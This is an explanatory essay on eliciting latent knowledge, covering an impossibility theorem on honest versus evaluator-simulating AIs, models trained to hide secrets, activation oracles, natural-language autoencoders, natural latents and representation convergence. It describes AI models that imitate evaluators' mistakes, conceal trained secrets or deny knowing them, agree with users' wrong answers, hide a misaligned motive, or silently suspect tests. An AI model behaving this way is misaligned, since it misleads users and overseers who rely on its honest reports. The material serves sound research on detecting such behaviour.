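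Forty labels would almost certainly rule out any single irrelevant variable. But a dictionary can also combine variables, for example by checking whether two are equal. There are about 500 billion pairs, and a random pair has roughly a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of matching all 40 labels, so an accidental match is again quite likely. More generally, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. The trainers' answers could therefore all be true under an interpretation in which "diamond" has nothing to do with diamonds.

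This is close to Quine's problem, but engineers can reduce the accidental matches by adding more labels and penalising long dictionaries. They could also train the reporter on the work of researchers who trace what each part of the network does, so that its answers have to fit the predictor's structure, but it would then copy those researchers' mistakes. None of this would help with a predictor like the robot with two identical rooms, where swapping the rooms changes nothing the trainers can observe.

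### What the impossibility theorem shows

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define ELK precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of causes and effects that includes the AI's answers and its reward. Developers can base the reward only on variables they can observe. An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable being asked about, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. So a football referee who trusts linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong.

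An AI is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible, even when the probabilities in its environment change. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an AI's honest answers are also truthful if it is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest AI by rewarding true answers.

One of their examples is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its judgements. The numbers here are invented, and the table compares an honest AI with one that imitates the engineer:

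| Situation | Honest AI | AI that imitates the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the engineer marks 1,000 programs correctly | 1,000 marks | 1,000 marks |
| Training: the engineer always misses one kind of bug, found in 10 of the 1,000 | 990 marks | 1,000 marks |
| Afterwards: 100 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer | 100 correct | 0 correct |

The second row illustrates their Theorem 5.1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an "evaluation simulator", their more general term for a human simulator. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random slips don't count, because if the engineer marks one program in ten wrongly at random, the correct verdict is still the most likely one for each program, and honesty still scores highest.

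Theorem 5.2 covers the first row, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. "Indifferent" means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either one. The result follows largely from this condition, because developers who can't tell which AI they will get can't be sure of getting the honest one.

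The result is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee based on good marks alone, but it doesn't show how likely training is to go wrong. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour honest AIs for some other reason, as ARC wanted its penalties to do.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI's model contains exactly the same variables as the real environment, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out differences of ontology, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. But the assumption also makes the theorem more worrying in one respect, because training could produce a dishonest AI even if it had all the same concepts as people. Convergence therefore wouldn't be enough to solve ELK. The AI would also have to generalize from its training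 examples in the way its developers intended.

### Secrets planted in language models

Other researchers have tried to extract hidden knowledge from real language models. Nobody can look up everything an ordinary model knows, so they usually train a secret into a model and test whether a method can find it. In an early example from 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

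Researchers have since trained models to keep more elaborate secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. They trained a second to follow instructions written in a simple code without revealing them, and a third to tailor its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knows it. Their most effective techniques worked without looking inside the model. In one, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes the sentence.

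Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to ARC's reporter. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training, which takes activations as input and answers questions about them. The question contains placeholders, and at each one the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

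h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, the formula multiplies v by five before adding it, so that v is neither too weak to detect nor strong enough to overwhelm everything else.

The oracle trained on about a million examples with known answers, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after a passage. None of the examples came from a model with a secret, but the oracle still identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than the best method that only reads and writes text.

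An oracle could also do well much as a human simulator would, by reconstructing the text the model was reading and drawing its own conclusions. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, and asked about details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14 percent, up from 5 percent before training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent.

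The oracles may not be the only reason these scores are low. The open models themselves answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did hardly better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no, so it is hard to say whether the models know, for example, that a person likes pizza.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracle to express doubt, so it often guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. If an auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, the auditor can collect twenty answers and see how many agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) presents four improvements to the training. It describes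 the gains in ability as marginal, although the oracles became noticeably more pleasant to use.

Confidence can also be misleading. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that lose the ability to report a concept after further training on it. They are usually confident in their wrong answers. Yet the concept is still there, because an ordinary oracle can report it and a simple measurement can detect it inside the failing oracle. According to a post about the paper, disabling some of the oracle's middle and later layers restores the ability. The oracle evidently received the information but lost it while turning it into words.

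### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

All these oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to avoid this. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, which the researchers measure as follows:

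score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is very similar to the ELK prize proposal for a reporter that is useful to a second AI, and it has the weakness ARC pointed out, that the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a subtler code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still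 expect that enough training would produce a code.

They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway through a couplet, a description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

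Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool, and less than 3 percent of the time without it. The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected a test in 16 percent of cases in one safety evaluation, although it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a set of programming problems and under 1 percent in real conversations. Nobody can check directly what Claude suspected, but the figures generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real.

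The descriptions often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

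### Telling the model about its evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model is trained instead of trying to read it afterwards. Each training example comes with a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any in its training data, in the hope that it will behave as if that evaluator were judging it.

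In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for objecting and s points for agreeing, where s measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, so a model without information about s would gain nothing on average by objecting. A model with that information would score highest by objecting whenever s was below 1. The researchers then tested whether the model would object at s = 0, outside its training range.

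The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6 percent is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked well in six of them and failed in the other three. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained models on politically slanted writing with a label for the slant, then asked for unbiased writing. The labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8 to 64.8 percent. The original model had scored 82.0 percent before it was trained on any slanted writing, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

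Harris and colleagues present their method as a way to draw on a model's latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center had already considered labelling data by the quality of the evaluator, and had a counterexample in which the model might learn to imitate each kind of evaluator in its training data, then behave badly when given a label that never occurred there. The addition experiment is modest evidence that this won't happen. The model could presumably add one-digit numbers already, and about half of its evaluators preferred the truth anyway, so it didn't have to go far beyond its training. It would have to go much further to answer as if its evaluator knew physics that no human does.

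### Hidden knowledge in familiar concepts

These experiments mostly test whether a method can reveal something that a model conceals or fails to mention. They don't test whether it can translate an unfamiliar concept. The planted secrets included the word "gold", a user's gender and a favourite food. The researchers had to choose secrets they could describe so that they could mark the answers. The addition experiment wasn't about secrets, but it also used a concept that people and models already share. An activation oracle also has the advantage of starting as a copy of the model it reads, whereas ARC's direct translator has to connect two models that may have nothing in common except the footage.

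The descriptions used to rebuild activations come closest to testing a real difference of ontology, because nobody decides in advance what they will be about. A score of 0.7 means they don't account for 30 percent of the variation in the activations. That could be noise, or detail that didn't fit into a few paragraphs, but it could also include concepts that English has no words for.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a person reads the description in the sense the model uses. Suppose a model, as the whales might, has a concept of undetached squid parts instead of whole squid, and uses the word "squid" for them. One copy would write "squid", the other would decode it in the same unusual sense, and together they would rebuild the activation perfectly. A person reading the description would think of a whole squid and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

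## Two agents who predict alike but think differently: the natural latents theorem

An honest reporter would be much easier to build if machines tended to form the same concepts as people. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that they often will. He hypothesized that most systems in the physical world have short summaries, because the information that matters far away from a system is much smaller than a full description of it. He also hypothesized that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use.

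*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the effects of the hairs are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. A robot watching from across the yard would presumably track the same things as the mouse.

A reader of Wentworth's post objected that people form different abstractions across languages, cultures and academic fields, although human brains are nearly identical. This is good evidence that minds don't all use the same concepts already, but weaker evidence against the claim, which Chan and colleagues count as part of the hypothesis, that general-purpose minds can all learn the same ones. Someone who has never seen snow, for instance, has no concept of it but will learn it from very few examples.

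Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment. In 2025, he and Lorell proved a narrower result that establishes when one mind can be certain that its concept has a translation in another mind.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell also call their two agents Alice and Bob, but these two observe the same world and don't have to talk. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of their values. They may explain the data with completely different latent variables.

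A latent variable mediates between the two parts if they are independent for anyone who knows its value. Suppose X₁ is the first 500 rolls of a die that may be loaded, and X₂ is the next 500. A lot of sixes in the first half suggests a lot in the second, because it suggests that the die favours six. Someone who already knows exactly how the die is loaded learns nothing about the second half from the first. In symbols, with λ for the value of the latent variable,

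P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

Wentworth and Lorell require this of both Alice's and Bob's latents, because a good model should explain why the parts of the data are related.

A latent variable is redundant if each part of the data is enough to determine it. If you cut up a photograph of a bicycle, you can tell the frame's colour from any piece that shows part of the frame. For data in two parts, x₁ and x₂, a latent λ is redundant if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂).

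A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. One example is the temperature of a settled gas in a closed container. Any chunk with enough molecules gives the temperature precisely. Two chunks that aren't too close together have nothing else in common, because collisions scramble the details of the molecules' motion. The loading of the die is only approximately natural, since 500 rolls give a good estimate of it but not the exact value. The bicycle's colour is redundant but may not mediate, because the patches also share the photograph's lighting.

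### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Her latent is a function of Bob's if the value of his always determines the value of hers.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice's latent is the bicycle's colour, which is either red or blue, and every patch shows it. Suppose also that some value of Bob's latent leaves red and blue equally likely. Bob's latent mediates, so the patches are independent given that value, and the probability that the first is red and the second is blue is ½ × ½ = ¼. But two patches of one frame never differ in colour, so Bob's latent can't have such a value. The same argument rules out any probability of red other than 0 or 1, so Bob's latent determines the colour. If Bob's latent is also natural, then Alice's latent determines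 his by the same argument, and the two latents differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values.

No condition weaker than redundancy guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which is a mediator because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

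The second half of the proof uses a Bob whose explanation of the first 500 rolls is the rolls themselves. Some agents can translate under weaker conditions. If Alice thinks about the exact probability of a six and Bob thinks about the odds, they can translate perfectly, even though 500 rolls aren't enough to determine either number exactly. The theorem's conditions are therefore what Alice needs if she knows only that Bob predicts well and that his latent mediates.

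*A visual guide to natural latents* gives an example of two such minds. In a field of tulips and sunflowers, the tulips are short and red and the sunflowers are tall and yellow. Alice sorts the plants into "tulips" and "sunflowers", and Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different limits for height and colour. You can tell a plant's kind from either its height or its colour, and within each kind, height and colour are unrelated. Alice's "tulip" and Bob's "snark" must therefore be the same category, up to a small error.

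This doesn't answer Quine. An undetached tulip part is present whenever a tulip is, and vice versa, so the theorem treats "tulip" and "undetached tulip part" as one variable. A machine told to protect the tulips would do much the same under either reading, but one told to count them might not. Alice and Bob also have to find out which of their words correspond, which Wentworth and Lorell say remains hard work.

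### Two batches of coin flips

The theorem also holds approximately. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and someone who can't choose between two equally likely answers is uncertain by one bit. Let ε₁ be the amount of information that the parts of the data still share once Bob's latent is known, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty that either part alone leaves about Alice's latent. Then

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

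*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof of the theorem behind this formula, using algebra instead of Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams.

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so ε₁ is zero. The median is almost redundant, since the two batches give different medians only about 1.8 percent of the time. When they do differ, it is nearly always because the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about the first batch's median by 0.058 bits on average, compared with one bit for someone who has seen neither.

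The formula therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. A direct calculation puts the actual error at about 0.041 bits, so the general formula overstates it by a factor of about three, which is tolerable.

The median is still not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. If Carol knows only that the coin favours heads, 900 heads in the first batch should make her expect more heads in the second than 600 would. The batches share nearly four bits of information about each other, and the median accounts for less than one. She could capture more by rounding her estimate of the bias to the nearest tenth, but the rounded estimates from the two batches would differ about 14 percent of the time. Finer rounding makes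 the latent a better mediator but less redundant.

A low average can also hide a failure that matters. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" to mean that the remaining entropy, which is an average, is close to zero. Suppose thieves visit the SmartVault on one night in a thousand. If the machine's latent determines whether the diamond is there on all the other nights but leaves even odds on that one, the average uncertainty is only 0.001 bits.

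### Whether competent agents predict alike

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this of agents that are good at many tasks. In the paper's setting, the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot's goal might be to carry out a repair step by step, or else to find an engineer. An agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

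Anyone who can set such an agent goals can work out the probabilities from its choices. Suppose, for example, that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The robot has to choose at the start between two goals: that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot will usually choose the likelier one. If the experimenter repeats the question with 40, 50 and so on, the number at which the robot changes its choice shows roughly how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues proved that a method of this kind can recover any transition probability P with an error of at most

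√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Longest goal (sub-goals) | Largest error if P is 50% | Largest error if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

Two agents that are good at long tasks must therefore have roughly the same information about common events, but not necessarily about rare ones. An agent that can handle goals with 101 steps could still act as if an event with a 1 percent chance never happened, because the permitted error is larger than the probability. The SmartVault's owners would worry most about such rare events.

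Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula predicts for agents that meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next state can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

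None of this shows that competent agents share concepts. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's probabilities, but say they aren't trying to recover the model the agent uses. They also start with a list of states and define every goal in terms of those states, so nobody could give an alien the goal about the lever without first explaining what a lever is.

A machine may also predict much better than people do, and then the theorem's assumption that both agents make the same predictions fails. The theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so people could choose data that they forecast as well as the machine. This is a sensible way to apply the theorem to flowers and bicycles, but it excludes the cases where people would most like to know what the machine knows.

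### Dividing up the data

Alice and Bob must also agree on what the two parts of the data are. Chan and colleagues had criticised earlier versions of the theory for depending on this choice. In their example, two particles are always close together, either both on the left of a box or both on the right. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, you can tell which side they are on from either one, so the side is redundant. But someone could describe the same particles by their midpoint and the gap between them. If the gap varies in the same way on both sides, you can't infer anything about the midpoint from it, so no information is redundant.

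Physicists use both descriptions, and neither is obviously the right one. A Bob who thinks in midpoints and gaps could still work out which side the particles are on, so Alice could probably teach him her concept. But the theorem doesn't show that he would have formed it himself. Whale researchers face this difficulty in practice, because they don't yet know which differences between clicks matter to a whale. The problem may be easier for people and machines that process the same images, since both can at least compare the same two parts, the left half and the right half.

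### How often natural latents exist

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For example, the heights of fathers and their adult sons are related, but sorting families into tall and short does not produce a natural latent. The heights are still related within each group, and a father near the boundary may have a son on the other side of it. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared feature. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting examples are usually approximate.

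Wentworth had described the claim that most physical systems have small summaries as "basically proven". Chan and colleagues pointed out that the theorems didn't address how small the summaries were. In his point-by-point reply, *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had claimed too much. He had assumed that if two parts of a system must match exactly in some respect, a small summary can describe what they share, but he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

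It would help if the theorem also covered noisier latents. One reader's example is a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but once you know whether the mirror is foggy, checking for goose pimples may add no information about it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like the temperature here a stochastic natural latent. Such latents are relatively easy to find in data by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

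Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, whose value each observation determines on its own. Here the deterministic latent would be something like "warm enough to fog the mirror", which works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", but later reported that it had a fatal flaw. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked with the proof checker Lean.

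The new proof shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. Readers soon reduced this factor to 96 and proved that it can't go below about 1.95. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of 17.7 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. A factor of 96 allows 0.96 bits, which is hardly better, whereas a factor of 2 would allow only 0.02. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the deterministic latent.

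### Translations that nobody can compute

A translation may exist but take too long to compute. Chan and colleagues point out that information theory doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of very large primes and Bob's is their product. Bob's latent completely determines Alice's, but no known method on an ordinary computer could factor the product in a reasonable time. Similarly, a direct translator might exist for a particular predictor but take longer than the age of the universe to run.

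Real minds have little reason to scramble their concepts this thoroughly, but milder versions are likely. A neural network might spread the information about one concept across thousands of numbers, mixed with everything else it has learned. The theorem guarantees that the information is there if its conditions hold, but does not limit how long it would take to extract.

The theorem also doesn't show that Bob ever forms Alice's concept. In 2023 Chan and colleagues noted that no theorem showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions, and this one doesn't either. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a mind with limited capacity will tend to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that accounts for the relation between the two parts of the data. This is plausible for a mind with little memory, but less so for a very large network, which may have room to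 store much more than the minimum.

### Concepts that come in a bundle

Natural latents may also fail to separate one concept from another. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, any patch of a spinning gear reveals how fast the gear is turning and how hot it is. The natural latent is the speed and the temperature together. Suppose Alice records these as 3 and 20, in some units, while Bob records their sum and difference, 23 and −17. The two descriptions contain the same information, so they are equivalent under the theorem, even though neither of Bob's numbers represents temperature. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds will prefer speed and temperature to such mixtures, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Charlie Steiner has raised the related worry that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment.

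Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation makes some progress towards separating concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which belong to two larger groups. A good model has one variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's, and one for the shape all the clusters share. Each variable covers only the points it affects. In an ideal model, any single point determines every variable that affects it, and two agents with ideal models can translate each concept together with the more general ones above it. When the models aren't ideal, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and the agents may only be able to translate a larger bundle of concepts together. The natural latents theorem is a special case.

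Condensation wouldn't separate the gear's speed from its temperature, though. It combines variables that affect exactly the same observations, and every patch of the gear reveals both.

### Whether people value natural latents

Wentworth has given at least 85 percent probability to the things people care about being natural abstractions, but is less sure about human values themselves. Trees and diamonds are good candidates for natural abstractions. *A visual guide to natural latents* suggests that "things that are polite to do in Victorian society" is a less natural category than "tulip", because someone who didn't know the society wouldn't grasp it from a few examples. But the same guide says a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. For example, painting all the world's tulips blue would change which concepts fit the flowers. Unlike an alien that had never read Victorian novels,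 a machine trained on them would have good reason to learn about politeness, since manners at one dinner party help predict manners at the next.

The redundancy requirement is harder to meet for some things people value. For example, someone may care a great deal about what a friend was thinking just before dying, but those thoughts may have left no trace in anything else, so no two separate observations would reveal them.

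A similar problem arises with the diamond in the SmartVault. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the views from two cameras, and a thief has put a perfect picture of the diamond in front of each camera. Neither view reveals that the diamond has gone, so its presence isn't a natural latent of the footage. People could choose other data, such as the arrangement of matter in the left and right halves of the diamond's pedestal, and the diamond's presence might well be a natural latent of those. But people and the machine would then need a shared way to describe things that the cameras don't show, and would have to agree on probabilities for them.

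## Separately trained neural networks compared

The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which one mind's concept must have a translation in another's, but it doesn't show whether real minds meet those conditions. Neural networks make this question easier to study because researchers can train two separately and compare their internal workings.

When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an embedding. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a list of a thousand marks a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. Training usually puts similar things close together. Researchers can therefore compare two networks by checking which things each one puts close together. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the tenth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the tenth in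 the other's.

### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose one network has learned from photographs and another from text, and each arranges six things along a line. The positions here are invented:

| Item | Position in image network | Nearest neighbour | Position in text network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog |
| Dog | 3 | Wolf | 1 | Cat |
| Wolf | 4 | Dog | 4 | Dog |
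| Car | 20 | Van | 20 | Van |
| Van | 23 | Bus | 21 | Car |
| Bus | 24 | Van | 24 | Van |

The image network puts dogs next to wolves, which they resemble, and the text network puts them next to cats, perhaps because people write about both as pets. The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how far the two agree:

score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours among the k nearest) / k

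With k = 1, the networks agree on four of the six items, so the score is 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.2, since each item has five possible neighbours. With k = 2, the score rises to 1, because every animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals, and likewise for the vehicles. The score at k = 2 therefore measures only whether both networks separate animals from vehicles, and doesn't reflect their disagreement about dogs.

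### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same world.

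Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled each other, while weak ones varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With the 1,024 pictures in the test, chance would give about 0.1 out of ten. They left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement blurred by noise.

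They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur together, and the best solution for them makes the similarity of two points equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log (P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

If waves and sand each appear in 10 percent of scenes and both appear in 4 percent, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. These frequencies are the same whether someone photographs the scenes or describes them, so both networks should learn the same similarities. But the proof requires every observation to preserve everything about the scene. Huh and colleagues gave two counterexamples: words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to convey a statement like "I believe in the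 freedom of speech" in a photograph.

### Translation without paired examples

To score shared neighbours, researchers need to know which caption belongs to which picture. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without any such pairs, though only between models that read text. They took a large collection of embeddings from one model and a collection from another model that had read different passages. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator that passes each embedding through a shared space and out into the other model's space. The translator has to meet three main requirements:

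1. A second network, which tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should fail.
2. An embedding translated into the other space and back should return to roughly where it started.
3. Two embeddings that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

A translation passed the test if it was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Across 20 combinations of five models, translations passed between 82 and 100 percent of the time on the kind of text used in training. Some of these models started from the same base network, which makes translation much easier, but pairs with different bases also scored at least 82 percent.

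The method did much worse on medical records. Its success rate ranged from 1 to 60 percent for models with different bases, and from 0 to 72 percent when one of the models was CLIP, which had learned from pictures as well as text. Even 1 percent is about 80 times better than chance, but it is far too low to translate reliably between models.

The translator also needs a lot of data. It was right 81 percent of the time with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, but only 1 percent of the time with 10,000. This is discouraging for efforts to translate whale codas, where only a few thousand may be available. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses simpler, linear transformations for the same purpose.

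Someone could use such a translator to read embeddings from an unknown model. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails into the space of a model they knew and reconstructed text from them. For the best pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed something about the contents of up to 80 percent of the emails, as judged by another language model.

This method would be riskier to use on a machine with unfamiliar concepts. The first requirement rewards translations that look like ordinary embeddings from the familiar model, so a concept that the familiar model lacks would probably be translated as one it has. Jha and colleagues could detect such mistakes because they had the original texts.

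### Larger samples and corrected scores

Two networks may pick the same neighbours for an item only because a small collection has no closer matches. If it contains only two pictures of cars, both networks will probably pair them. With a million pictures, an image network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a text network finds a caption about the same model of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection while keeping k at 10. Agreement between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still thousands of times better than chance, but the networks share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

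Agreement between image and text networks held up when k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, grew in proportion to the collection. In a collection of 15 million items, the nearest 1% to a picture is 150,000 items. A translator could use agreement this coarse to tell that a picture shows a car, but probably not which car. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones, although better at reasoning, agreed less with image networks than the earlier trend predicted.

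*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two other reasons for high scores. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of points give higher scores to networks with longer lists of numbers, even if the points are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the best match may score high by chance.

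To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded how high the scores still went. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed, then

corrected score = (original score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. For example, an original score of 0.3 with τ = 0.2 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues replied that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about a hundredth of the collection, so even shared neighbours may reflect agreement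 only on broad categories.

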